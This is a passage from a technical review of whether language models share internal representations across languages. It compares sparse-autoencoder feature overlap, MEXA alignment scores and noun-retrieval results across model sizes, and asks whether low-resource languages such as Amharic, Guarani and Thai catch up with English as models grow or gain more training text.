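In *How LLMs Learn*, an earlier version of that work, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) followed one 1.8-billion-parameter model through training. They trained a separate SAE at each of six checkpoints and sorted the features into English, Japanese and mixed. Near the start, most features were mixed, but only because they responded to seemingly random tokens. A raw count of mixed features would therefore have given a high score for shared features to a model that had learned almost nothing. Single-language features became more common by the middle of training. Mixed features then increased again, and these responded to related meanings in both languages, such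 as phrases that define a term. These meaning-based features appeared late, even though the full training corpus had 592 billion Japanese tokens.

### Overlap rises with the length of the text

Anthropic's researchers later noticed that their overlap scores increased with the length of the sample. Some increase is likely whenever researchers pool features over a whole text. Suppose each feature has probability $p$ of being active at any token, independently of everything else. After $T$ tokens it has been active at least once with probability $q$, and two unrelated texts of that length have an overlap of about $J$:

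$$q=1-(1-p)^T,\qquad J\approx\frac{q}{2-q}$$

With $p=0.001$, the overlap is 0.05 after 100 tokens and 0.46 after 1,000, though the texts have nothing in common.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, considered two explanations for the trend. The overlap might come mostly from spurious activations or from features unrelated to meaning, such as those that track position in the text. Alternatively, the model might build a fuller representation of the content as it processes the text, and that representation might be more similar across languages.

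To choose between the two explanations, they compared only the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and then only the last sentences. Sentences are about equally long in both places, so spurious activations should produce similar scores. The last sentences usually overlapped more. In unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more. Features that track position would have raised the overlap between unrelated last sentences too, so both results favour the second explanation.

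This is good evidence that context makes translations more alike inside the model. But holding sentence length fixed removes the pooling effect without measuring it, so the result doesn't show how much of the original trend came from context. Jermyn and Gurnee ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without the text length and token position. Karne's 0.39 for English and Russian came from the last token of single sentences, so it can't be compared with a score pooled over paragraphs. The size of the doubling in Haiku might also differ with shorter texts, if larger models make better use of context.

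Pooling also lowers the measured overlap for languages that the tokenizer splits into many tokens. If the number of distinct active features grew in proportion to the number of tokens, the overlap between English and Guarani could not exceed 26/55, or 0.47, at Qwen3 8B's average token counts, even if every English feature reappeared in the Guarani sentence. The actual effect should be smaller, because the same feature is often active on several neighbouring tokens.

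### Model family or model size?

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) compared five models from four families on 250 school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They had each model reason through every problem in every language and kept only the problems that model solved in all six.

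They trained SAEs at 11 to 20 layers per model, with 128 active features per token. They then counted how many of the 128 were active in two languages at the same distance from the end of the reasoning. The table gives the range across layers for SAEs trained only to reconstruct activations. The training column is the average number of activations per layer used to train an SAE, divided by its number of features.

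| Model | Parameters | Problems kept | Training activations per feature | Active features shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 151 | 31 | 11–62% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 202 | 38 | 13–51% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 137 | 12 | 87–96% |
| Phi-3 mini | 3.8 billion | 63 | 5 | 1–17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 60 | 4 | 4–6% |

Sharing rises similarly towards the later layers in both Qwen models. Whether the larger model shares more depends on the measure. Its peak CKA is higher (0.79 compared with 0.69), but its peak share of common features is lower (51% compared with 62%). Part of the CKA difference may come from width, since the larger model has 2,560 dimensions and the smaller one 2,048. The larger model's SAE also has more features, which may divide the same concepts more finely.

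In this sample, the numbers vary much more by model family than by size. The four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters range from 1% to 96%, which Bogdanov and Huang take as a sign that architecture matters more than scale. But I doubt that the numbers measure the same thing in each model.

Most of Gemma's overlap does not depend on the content of the problem. Bogdanov and Huang replaced the values of shared features with values from another language and measured how much the model's next-word prediction changed. At the Gemma layer they checked, values from a different problem disturbed the prediction no more than values from the same problem. They attribute this to Gemma sharing about 90% of its active features whatever the problem. A baseline of unrelated texts, like Anthropic's, would remove most of that overlap.

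The features' values also differed between languages. Swapping these values changed Gemma's most likely next word in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer.

Llama's 4–6% may be too low. Llama and Phi solved the fewest problems in all six languages, so their SAEs had by far the least training data, and a poorly trained SAE could easily miss shared features. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that a larger Llama model (Llama 3 8B) and Aya 23 8B often encode grammatical concepts in features shared by many languages. Removing only the multilingual features reduced the accuracy of classifiers for those concepts to near chance across languages.

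In Qwen, sharing peaks near the end of the network, whereas Anthropic found mostly language-specific features there. The choice of text may explain this difference, because the answers are numbers in every language. Bogdanov and Huang inspected the most consistently shared features in four of the models and found that many responded to the punctuation before an answer or to the verb that introduces it.

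Among small models, family therefore seems to matter at least as much as size, but families differ in training data, tokenizer and SAE quality as well as architecture. The only comparison within a family covers a 2.4-fold difference in parameters, and its result is consistent with either a large effect of size over a wider range or no effect.

### Why theory predicts convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a broader argument that sharing should grow with scale. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data are converging on one statistical model of the world. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also resembled vision models more closely, the finding that Gröger and colleagues re-examined. However, the resemblance reached only 0.16 on a nearest-neighbour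 score with a maximum of 1, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link with performance is limited to that kind of score.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. A larger model is more likely to find the best representation, if one exists and there is enough data. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, and the researchers expect this bias to strengthen with size.

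They also prove convergence in an idealised world where every event has exactly one description in each medium. The proof covers models that learn to distinguish descriptions that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, the dot product of two representations comes to equal a measure of how much more often the descriptions occur together than chance would predict, plus a constant:

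$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c$$

If English and Amharic texts described the same events equally often, the logarithm would be the same for a pair of English sentences as for their Amharic translations. The dot products would then be equal up to a constant.

Matching dot products mean that the sentences form the same pattern in both languages, but the two patterns can be oriented differently, so an auditor's probe trained on English might still fail on Amharic. Doshi and colleagues observed this in models trained on two artificial languages without sentences that mixed them. More training data made the languages' patterns similar, but a probe trained on one language still did not work well on the other.

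The argument also depends on having enough text to estimate the probabilities. Suppose two ideas occur together once per hundred million tokens. A trillion tokens of English would contain about 10,000 examples, while ten million tokens of Amharic would probably contain none. Extra parameters cannot supply the missing examples, although a multilingual model might infer the connection from English if it has linked the Amharic words to English ones.

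Huh and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They suggest that how closely two representations can align depends on how much information their inputs share and on the capacity of the models. Scaling up a model raises its capacity but doesn't add information to the Amharic text.

Doshi and colleagues studied models trained on two artificial languages that share abstract rules but not surface rules. By their account, models learn the surface rules first, so a model with too little text in one language may never learn the abstract rules that would link it to the other. Similarity between the two languages in the model weakened as one language's share of a fixed amount of data fell. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that separately trained monolingual models become more similar with more training text.

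Another common reason to expect a shared space is that it saves parameters, since representing a concept such as "small" once takes less capacity than representing it separately in a hundred languages. But this pressure should be strongest in small models. A large model has room for separate copies, so the need to save parameters would by itself lead to less sharing with scale, and only a bias towards simple solutions would reverse that. The prediction is even less certain for a language with little text. Sharing would help such a language most, but the language contributes so little to the training objective that a large model might do nearly as well by memorising its few texts.

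### What English, French and Chinese leave open

Anthropic's result suggests that $A_{\text{high}}(N)$ rises with $N$ but gives no value for $A_{\text{low}}(N)$. If $A_{\text{low}}(N)$ rises more slowly, the alignment gap widens as $N$ grows.

Pairs with Chinese gain a lot from scale, but this doesn't show that languages far from English benefit most, because Chinese also has plenty of training text. Amharic, like Chinese, differs from English in script and ancestry, but it has little training text, so we can't tell from the Chinese result whether scale would help there.

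Even a language with a fair amount of text may share fewer features than these three. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared features for grammatical agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, at three points in the training of the multilingual model BLOOM. It examined only one middle layer. Hindi had less overlap with the other languages, and most of its overlap came from features that detect punctuation or parentheses. The study suggests that Hindi and Arabic may keep language-specific features because their agreement systems are more complex or because the training data represents them poorly.

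Both methods of counting shared features would also have to change before they could be applied to low-resource languages. Anthropic used Claude's own translations, and errors in a Guarani translation would lower the overlap even if the model represented correct Guarani well. Bogdanov and Huang kept only problems solved in every language, and doing the same with Guarani would discard most of the cases in which a model understands it poorly.

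## Do low-resource languages align better in larger models?

Most low-resource languages align better with English in a larger model. Few studies compare model sizes, though, and they disagree on whether the gap closes. In the broadest comparison, which covers about 200 languages, low-resource languages gain more than high-resource ones, which have little room to improve. In a study of nouns, Thai aligns no better at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion. In a model that links text to images, Basque and Luxembourgish do worse as the model grows. The language models in these comparisons came out between 2022 and 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones.

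### The best layer improves more than the average layer

Kargaran and colleagues computed MEXA scores for nine models, but they tested only Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, at two sizes. These are its average scores across languages:

| Sentences | Layers | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200, 116 languages | Average layer | 0.396 | 0.411 |
| FLORES-200, 116 languages | Best layer | 0.654 | 0.773 |
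| Bible, 101 languages | Average layer | 0.210 | 0.317 |
| Bible, 101 languages | Best layer | 0.421 | 0.660 |

On the Bible verses, both scores rise a lot. On FLORES-200, only the best-layer score does.

A possible explanation is that strong alignment occupies a smaller share of the 70B model's 80 layers than of the 8B model's 32. On FLORES-200, the layer average is 61% of the best-layer score in the 8B model and 53% in the 70B model. Many high-resource languages already score close to 1 at their best layer, so they have little room to improve there, but their average still falls if a smaller share of layers is strongly aligned. Their losses could cancel the gains of other languages. On the Bible verses, where the layer average is 50% of the best-layer score in the smaller model and 48% in the larger, more languages have room to improve. This explanation is conjecture. Kargaran and colleagues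 plot scores layer by layer only for Llama 1 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the same plot for the 70B model would test it.

The best-layer score is probably the better guide to the effect of size. Its correlation with accuracy on the reading test Belebele is only slightly lower in the larger model (0.92 compared with 0.94), whereas the layer average's correlation falls from 0.95 to 0.83. Huang and colleagues found a similar decline in Qwen 2.5, where MEXA's correlation with Belebele was 0.74 in the 7B model and 0.61 in the 14B model. An auditor can also choose which layer to read, so poor alignment in the other layers matters less. However, each language's score comes from its own best layer, so alignment would be somewhat worse in some languages for a probe that reads one fixed layer.

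Other differences between models affect these scores more than size does. Google's Gemma 2 9B has a higher layer average on FLORES-200 than Llama 3.1 70B (0.509 compared with 0.411), although its best-layer score is lower (0.719 compared with 0.773). Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are nearly the same size, but the best-layer score rose from 0.25 to 0.65 between them, over three times the gain from 8B to 70B. Training data may be the main reason, since alignment also rose with the amount of training text in Zhou and colleagues' separately trained models.

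### Low-resource languages rise but stay behind

An average over 116 languages mixes French with Amharic, so it can't show whether the gap between them closes. Kargaran and colleagues also publish a best-layer figure for each of 203 combinations of language and script, but they multiply it by the model's Belebele accuracy in English. On the MEXA leaderboard, Kargaran and colleagues make the same kind of adjustment. It helps to predict test results, but it raises the figures of any model that is better at English, even if its alignment is no better. Dividing by the English accuracy (0.877 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.946 for the 70B model and 0.918 for Gemma 2 9B) recovers the alignment scores:

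| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Irish | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Uyghur | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Guarani | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Khmer | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Yoruba | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Jinghpaw | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Amharic | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Tigrinya | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Every language here except French scores higher in the 70B model than in the 8B model, but the gains vary widely. Khmer, Guarani and Yoruba have nearly the same score in the 8B model, but score 0.62, 0.47 and 0.32 in the 70B model. Tigrinya, which is related to Amharic and spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, gains only 0.03. On a test of 100 sentences, that is three more matches, which could easily be chance.

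A language's alignment may improve and still be too low to be useful. Under the idealised formula that converts MEXA scores to test accuracy, a language needs a score of about 0.49 in the 70B model to reach 60% on Belebele. Khmer and Uyghur reach that score, Guarani falls just short, and Yoruba, Jinghpaw, Amharic and Tigrinya are far below it.

The Gemma column shows that alignment depends heavily on the model family. Amharic scores twice as high in Gemma 2 9B as in a Llama model with almost eight times as many parameters, but Uyghur and Guarani score less than half as high in Gemma as in that Llama model. An auditor therefore can't infer from a model's size, or even from its average score, which low-resource languages it aligns well.

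Any single language could be unrepresentative, so the table below groups the MEXA scores by how much text each language has. The groups are based on some of the tiers in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026), which sorts 30 languages by their number of characters in MADLAD-400, a large multilingual collection of web text. The top group is Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch. The middle group is Xhosa, Zulu, Igbo, Yoruba and Sesotho, and the bottom group is Oromo, Ewe, Twi, Lingala and Wolof.

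| Characters in MADLAD-400 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gap to top group, 8B | Gap to top group, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 200 billion | 1.00 | 0.99 | | |
| 100 to 500 million | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Under 100 million | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The gap shrinks by about a third for the middle group and a fifth for the bottom group. Scores roughly double in both groups, but even the 70B model fails on two out of three sentences in the bottom group.

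These gaps close partly because the top group has reached the maximum score. Comparing the African groups with Irish avoids this problem, because Irish is a low-resource language in the NLLB scheme that still had room to improve. As models get larger, Irish and both African groups all rise by about 1 in log-odds, so the gaps between them hardly change. The African languages therefore seem to catch up mainly with languages whose scores can't rise any further.

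The writing system can matter as much as the language. FLORES-200 includes Minangkabau, a language of Sumatra, in both Latin and Arabic script. From the 8B to the 70B model, its score rises from 0.78 to 0.86 in Latin script and from 0.06 to 0.14 in Arabic script, so the gap between the two scripts stays at 0.72. Standard Arabic scores close to 1 in Arabic script in both models, but when romanised it scores only 0.27 in the smaller model and 0.49 in the larger one. Testing a language in one script may therefore reveal little about how a model handles it in another.

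### Wider activations could produce much of the rise

Llama 3.1 70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, twice as many as the 8B model's, and greater width can raise MEXA scores by itself. Suppose again that each activation is evenly spread noise except for a small shared part. With 100 sentences, doubling the width would then raise a score of 0.16 to about 0.36, and a score of 0.26 to about 0.56. The two African groups scored 0.16 and 0.26 in the 8B model and 0.33 and 0.50 in the 70B model, so width alone could account for their entire gain.

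The true effect is probably smaller, because real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have dimensions. Width also can't explain why Khmer gained almost three times as much as Yoruba from a similar start, or why Amharic does so well in Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have only 3,584 dimensions. But no one has recomputed the Llama scores after projecting both models' activations onto the same number of dimensions. So far, the rise shows that translations are easier to find in the larger model, but not that the languages share more of their representations.

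The difference may not matter for some purposes, such as probing, because a probe also benefits when unrelated content interferes less with the direction it uses. The difference matters more for the claim that a low-resource language has joined the shared concept space, because that claim is about how much of the representation the languages have in common.

### Thai gains nothing in Llama 2

Peng and Søgaard tested ten models, including Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used the chat versions of these models and asked them, in English, to summarise each noun in one word of the noun's own language. They took the activation at the end of the prompt as the noun's vector and looked up the nearest English noun. The table shows how often this was the correct one, without any rotation between languages:

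| Language | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 60.4% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Basque | 15.5% | 20.3% | 20.2% |
| Thai | 2.6% | 1.4% | 2.4% |

The gap between French and Thai is 58 points in the smallest model and 59 in the largest. Basque gains about 5 points between 7B and 13B, and nothing after that.

Fitting a rotation still leaves Thai poorly aligned. With a rotation fitted to 3,000 nouns, Llama 2 13B correctly matches 63% of abstract nouns, such as "failure", in French but only 2% in Thai. In the 70B model, the rotation lowers French accuracy over all test nouns from 62% to 49%. The likely cause is overfitting, since the model's activations have far more dimensions than there are nouns to fit.

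These results are much less encouraging than the MEXA scores, but the two studies used different tests and models. A single noun gives the model no context, while a FLORES-200 sentence contains names, numbers and other clues to its meaning. Llama 2 is also a much weaker multilingual model than Llama 3.1. The results are compatible if scale helps only once a model has learned something about a language, but neither study tests this directly.

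Llama 2 does far better in Basque than in Thai, even though a web corpus that Peng and Søgaard cite has about a hundred times as much Thai (10.8 billion tokens, compared with 105 million for Basque). Basque uses the Latin script, but only about 5% of the Basque nouns are spelled the same as their English equivalents, too few to explain a score of 20%. The proportions of Basque and Thai in Llama 2's own training data may be quite different from those in the web corpus.

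Results are mixed in the other model families. Peng and Søgaard conclude that larger models in a family generally align better. Many of their comparisons support this, but it doesn't show whether the gap between languages narrows. In mT0, a family based on Google's multilingual model mT5, the result depends on how the researchers extract each noun's vector. The gap between French and Thai falls from 24 points at 1.2 billion parameters to 16 at 13 billion when they average the activations over the noun's tokens, but grows from 11 to 23 points when they use the prompt.

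In the BLOOMZ models from the BigScience research project, accuracy improves with scale for Basque but not for Thai. With the prompt and a fitted rotation, Basque accuracy rises from 8% at 1.7 billion parameters to 21% at 7.1 billion, while French rises from 45% to 56%. Thai, which was absent from the models' original training data, stays at 0.5%; Basque was included in that data. The gap between French and Basque narrows only from 37 to 34 percentage points, although the ratio of French to Basque accuracy falls from 5.5 to 2.6.

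### Are all languages equally alignable?

Despite these differences, Peng and Søgaard suggest that the concept spaces of all the languages they studied are almost equally alignable with English. If that were true, an auditor could correct for poor alignment by fitting a rotation for each language. They base this claim on their ceiling scores, which they computed with the test nouns included in the fit.

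The results for Llama 2 70B show why this is misleading. Here the vectors come from each noun's last token, without a prompt:

| Language | Ceiling, fitted to test nouns too | Nouns left out of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| French | 85.9% | 24.4% |
| Basque | 88.0% | 4.3% |
| Thai | 89.9% | 0.6% |

Thai has the highest ceiling and the lowest accuracy on new nouns. The rotation has mostly memorised its training pairs and captured little real correspondence between Thai and English.

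The ceilings differ between languages even when Peng and Søgaard use the prompt. In Llama 2, the ceiling rises from 87% in the 7B model to 96% in the 70B model for French, from 71% to 88% for Basque, and from 38% to 59% for Thai. The gaps between French and the other two languages are smaller in the 70B model, but this may not reflect better alignment, because that model also has twice as many dimensions in which to fit the same nouns.

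However, a large number of dimensions doesn't guarantee a high ceiling. BLOOMZ 7.1B has activations as wide as Llama 2 7B's, but its ceiling for Thai without the prompt is 11%, compared with 71% in Llama 2. Ceilings therefore partly reflect how distinct a model's representations are, but they are poor evidence that a map between two languages exists and that an auditor could find it.

### A larger image-and-text model widened the gap

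The clearest case of a widening gap comes from CLIP, a type of model whose image and text encoders learn to give matching images and captions similar vectors. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (de Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà, 2026) compares two multilingual CLIP models. The smaller model's image encoder has 87 million parameters, and the larger model's has 632 million. The larger model also has a larger text encoder.

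The researchers used 210 street scenes and 11 nouns, such as "car" and "pedestrian", in 13 languages. For each noun, they measured its similarity to every part of an image and outlined the regions where the similarity was highest. They then compared these regions with those for the English noun by dividing the area the two sets shared by the total area they covered. A score of 1 means the regions for the two words are identical.

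| Languages | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 0.612 | 0.608 |
| Low-resource (Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish) | 0.498 | 0.465 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.143 |

Basque fell by 0.056 and Luxembourgish by 0.076, while Arabic gained 0.033 and Simplified Chinese 0.039. The low-resource average includes Arabic, which most classifications treat as a high-resource language. Without Arabic, that average would have fallen by 0.066, and the gap would have widened by about twice as much. De Curtò and colleagues suggest that the larger text encoder helps languages that are common in the training data but poorly tokenized, such as Arabic, and can't make up for missing data in Basque and Luxembourgish.

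The study reports extremely small p-values for the difference between high-resource and low-resource languages, but these overstate the certainty. They are based on 2,310 combinations of image and noun per language, which come from only 11 nouns. Each noun has the same text vector in all 210 images, so one badly represented word affects 210 of these combinations. With three low-resource languages, we also can't tell how common the pattern is.

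The larger model also divides images more finely, into a grid of 16 by 16 patches rather than 7 by 7. Its outlined regions can therefore differ in finer detail, which could lower its overlap scores for every language. But de Curtò and colleagues also compared how two languages rank all positions in an image, without drawing any outlines. On that measure, the average correlation with English rose from 0.876 in the smaller model to 0.890 in the larger one for high-resource languages, and fell from 0.727 to 0.694 for low-resource ones. The finer grid alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the gap widened.

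The result applies only partly to language models. CLIP text encoders are trained to match captions to images, not to generate text, and are much smaller than the language models above. The test also compares image regions rather than text vectors, so its results depend on the image encoder, which changed too. Still, the study shows that a larger model can improve results for some languages and worsen them for others, which is a good reason to test each language separately.

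### Newer families lack a direct comparison

Recent families such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3 come in several sizes, so they are well suited to a direct test. In the closest study so far, Meyer and Buys examined nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. However, they measured how a model arranges tokens within each language, not how closely that language matches English.

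For each language, the study computed the average cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens from FLORES sentences. A high average means that the tokens crowd into a narrow region, which may make different meanings harder to distinguish. The study also calculated the rank correlation between this average and the amount of text each language has in MADLAD-400. A correlation of −1 would mean that languages with less text always have a higher average similarity.

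| Family | Parameters | Correlation at the middle layer | Correlation at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 and 3.1 | 1B, 3B, 8B | −0.89, −0.89, −0.93 | −0.88, −0.90, −0.95 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B, 4B, 8B | −0.85, −0.91, −0.89 | −0.73, −0.74, −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B | 0.47, −0.75, −0.71 | −0.42, −0.40, −0.25 |

If scale made the amount of text less important, these correlations would be closer to zero in larger models. At the final layer, this happens in Gemma and in the largest Qwen model, but not in Llama. At the middle layer, where alignment is usually strongest, in every family the correlation is at least as strong in the largest model as in the smallest.

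The rank correlation could remain at −0.9 even if the differences between languages shrank, because it depends only on their order. Meyer and Buys also used IsoScore, which is higher if the activations vary evenly across all dimensions. Its correlation with the amount of text was inconsistent at the middle layer (between 0.06 and 0.20 in the Llama models) and clearest at the final layer. The evidence that low-resource languages have a distinct geometry is therefore strongest in a layer that matters less for shared meaning.

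The languages with the most text are nearly all European and those with the least are all African, so part of the effect may come from how closely the languages are related. Amharic showed a different pattern from other languages with similar amounts of text. Meyer and Buys attribute this to its script, because Amharic shares no tokens with the other languages in the study.

*Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) measures alignment with English directly, but at only one size per model family. It compares 27 variants of alignment scores in Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B, using 44 languages. The variant that best predicted accuracy on Belebele differed between models. Even the best one reached a correlation of only 0.70 in the base version of Gemma 3, compared with 0.92 in Qwen3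 and 0.97 in Ministral. A study of several sizes should therefore report more than one score, since one could track alignment well in one family and poorly in another.

Al Ali and colleagues also partly answer the objection that MEXA compares each language only with English. In Qwen3 14B, they compared each language's alignment with English to its average alignment with all the other languages. When they measured alignment by retrieval with position-weighted activations, as in MEXA, the correlation was 0.95. By this measure, a language that is close to English in this model is usually close to the others too. With a plain average over tokens, the correlation was only 0.55.

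Repeating the MEXA comparison on a newer model family would take few resources. It needs access to the models' weights and 100 parallel sentences per language. Ideally, researchers would publish the scores for every layer and language, with and without a correction for model width.

### The comparisons side by side

Only the Llama 3.1 comparison covers many low-resource languages. Several of the others compare French with only one language, so the direction of their results is less certain.

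| Study | Models and sizes | Languages | Measure | Change in the gap with scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargaran and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Four European and ten African | MEXA, best layer | Narrows, from 0.74 to 0.49 and from 0.84 to 0.66 |
| Peng and Søgaard | Llama 2, 7B to 70B | French and Thai | Noun retrieval with a prompt, no rotation | None (58 and 59 points) |
| Peng and Søgaard | Llama 2, 7B to 70B | French and Basque | Noun retrieval with a prompt, no rotation | Narrows slightly, from 45 to 42 points |
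| Peng and Søgaard | mT0, 1.2B to 13B | French and Thai | Noun retrieval, no rotation | Narrows without the prompt, widens with it |
| Peng and Søgaard | BLOOMZ, 1.7B to 7.1B | French and Basque | Noun retrieval with a prompt, after rotation | Narrows slightly, from 37 to 34 points |
| De Curtò and colleagues | CLIP, image encoders of 87M and 632M | Twelve, each compared with English | Overlap of image regions | Widens, from 0.114 to 0.143 |
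| Meyer and Buys | Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, 1B to 12B | 30 | Crowding of tokens within each language | Not measured; the link with amount of text persists at the middle layer |

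## Is it model size or training data that brings a language in?

Most low-resource languages align better with English in Llama 3.1 70B than in the 8B model, but the extra parameters may not be the only cause. Models can also differ in how much text they were trained on, how that text is divided between languages, and how the tokenizer splits it. Experiments that change one of these factors at a time suggest that a model needs training text in a language before extra parameters help much with that language. Most of these experiments use small models, and none covers the largest models now in use.

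### Why published models rarely answer the question

Developers tend to increase parameters and training text together, because small models gain less from extra text. A new generation of models usually also has a new mix of languages, and often a new tokenizer. Comparisons across families combine all these changes. Amharic, for instance, aligns better in Gemma 2 9B than in Llama 3.1 70B, so something other than size must matter, but we can't tell what from this comparison. In the CLIP comparison, where the gap widened, both the text encoder and the image encoder changed.

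Even two model sizes from the same generation can be hard to compare. Developers rarely publish their training text, so outsiders can't check whether both models were trained on the same amount of Yoruba. A developer who doubles the total amount of text may add hardly any Yoruba, because the web contains so little. Yoruba's share of the text would then fall by about half, and a language's share could affect alignment differently from its amount.

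Researchers who want to separate the causes therefore train their own models or use one of the few families with public training records.

### Models that each learned one language

Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether the amount of training text matters. Their main models come from Goldfish, a family of models each trained on one language with 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 MB of text, adjusted so that each amount carries about the same information in every language. Across 36 language pairs, the average CKA between models rose at every step from 5 to 1,000 MB, while the score for shuffled sentences stayed low.

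But the models also differ in size. Those trained on 5 or 10 MB of text have 39 million parameters, and those trained on 100 or 1,000 MB have 125 million. Only the steps from 5 to 10 MB and from 100 to 1,000 MB isolate the effect of the amount of text. CKA rises in both, so more text improves alignment even when the number of parameters stays the same.

Zhou and colleagues also report that alignment strengthens with model scale, but their evidence is weaker. The English and Chinese Goldfish models, with 125 million parameters each, have a CKA of 0.82 at the last layer (0.23 when shuffled). Pythia and Zh-Pythia, an English and a Chinese model with 1.4 billion parameters each, reach only 0.70 (0.16 when shuffled). Because the two pairs also differ in training text and tokenizers, this comparison doesn't show whether size helps or hurts alignment.

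Zhou and colleagues compared 1,000 MB models of Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic with the English one. The last column of the table below rescales each score by the gap between the shuffled score and the maximum, much as Gröger and colleagues do. The French and Chinese scores are from the last layer and the others from the middle layer.

| Language | CKA with English | Shuffled | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
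| French | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Tagalog | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Chinese | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Swahili | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Uzbek | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Amharic | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

With equal amounts of training text, Tagalog and Swahili match English about as well as Chinese does. Uzbek is slightly behind, and Amharic is lower but not by much. In Llama 3.1 8B, Amharic had a MEXA score of 0.05 and French had 1.00. Some of the contrast may come from the measures, since the first comparison uses CKA, which ignores rotations, and MEXA doesn't. Still, nothing about Amharic itself seems to prevent a model from arranging its sentences much as an English model arranges English ones, so scarcity of text may be what keeps it out of the shared space.

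English may have leaked into the other corpora. Zhou and colleagues checked 5,000 lines from each corpus and identified 1.54% of the Swahili lines as English. At that rate, the Swahili corpus would contain about 15 MB of English, more than the entire corpus of the 10 MB models. But only 0.18% of the Uzbek lines were English, and Uzbek still aligned well, so leakage probably isn't the main explanation.

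Alignment varied even among the nine main languages, which all had the same amount of text, so scarcity doesn't fully explain it. The best predictor was similarity in grammar. The rank correlation between CKA and grammatical distance was −0.64, compared with −0.43 between CKA and how poorly the two models predicted text in their own languages. English and German had a CKA of 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic had 0.64.

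1,000 MB, which corresponds to about a billion characters of English, is a lot of text for a low-resource language. In the web collection that Meyer and Buys used, Yoruba has at most half that much and Wolof less than a tenth. The result suggests what more text would do for such languages, but the text may not exist. A multilingual model could perhaps make up for the shortage by learning from other languages, which separate models can't do.

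### Help from a dominant language

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Imbalance Can Boost Cross-lingual Generalisation*, tested how far a rare language benefits from a common one. They used two copies of English, so that the languages had identical grammar and meaning but no tokens in common. To make the copies, they duplicated every token in the vocabulary and encoded each passage at random with either the originals or the duplicates.

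The models had 85 million parameters and were trained on 1.2 billion tokens. They were compared on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. When the two clones had equal shares of the text, they didn't help each other. Perplexity was 26.1 in both, compared with 25.3 for a model trained only on one clone's half. With a 90/10 split, perplexity in the rarer clone was 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained only on that tenth. Adding the dominant clone's text helped the rarer clone about as much as doubling its own text.

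Imbalance also improved alignment. At the tenth of 12 layers, the cosine similarity between equivalent passages was 0.46 with equal shares and 0.90 with the 90/10 split. (Cosines can mislead, but here the perplexities point the same way.)

With ten clones, a language could even do better with less text. Perplexity was around 35.5 when the text was split equally, at about 120 million tokens per clone. When one clone made up half the text, the other nine had 67 million tokens each, but their perplexity improved to 33.4.

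The benefit of imbalance grew with longer training and was stronger in a model with 303 million parameters than in one with 85 million trained on the same text. In the larger model, the 90/10 split gave better results in both clones than equal shares did. A model with 11 million parameters also benefited more than the 85-million one, so the benefit doesn't simply increase with size. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that limited capacity forces the smallest model to share, while the largest generalizes better.

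For a real pair, English and French, the effects were much weaker. When 10% of the training text was French, perplexity in French was 31.9, compared with 34.1 for a model trained on the same French text alone. Adding English helped about as much as 5% more French text would, or 27% more if the two languages share tokens for strings they have in common. The benefit over French-only training disappeared with longer training, perhaps because the amount of French text grew too and the model needed English less.

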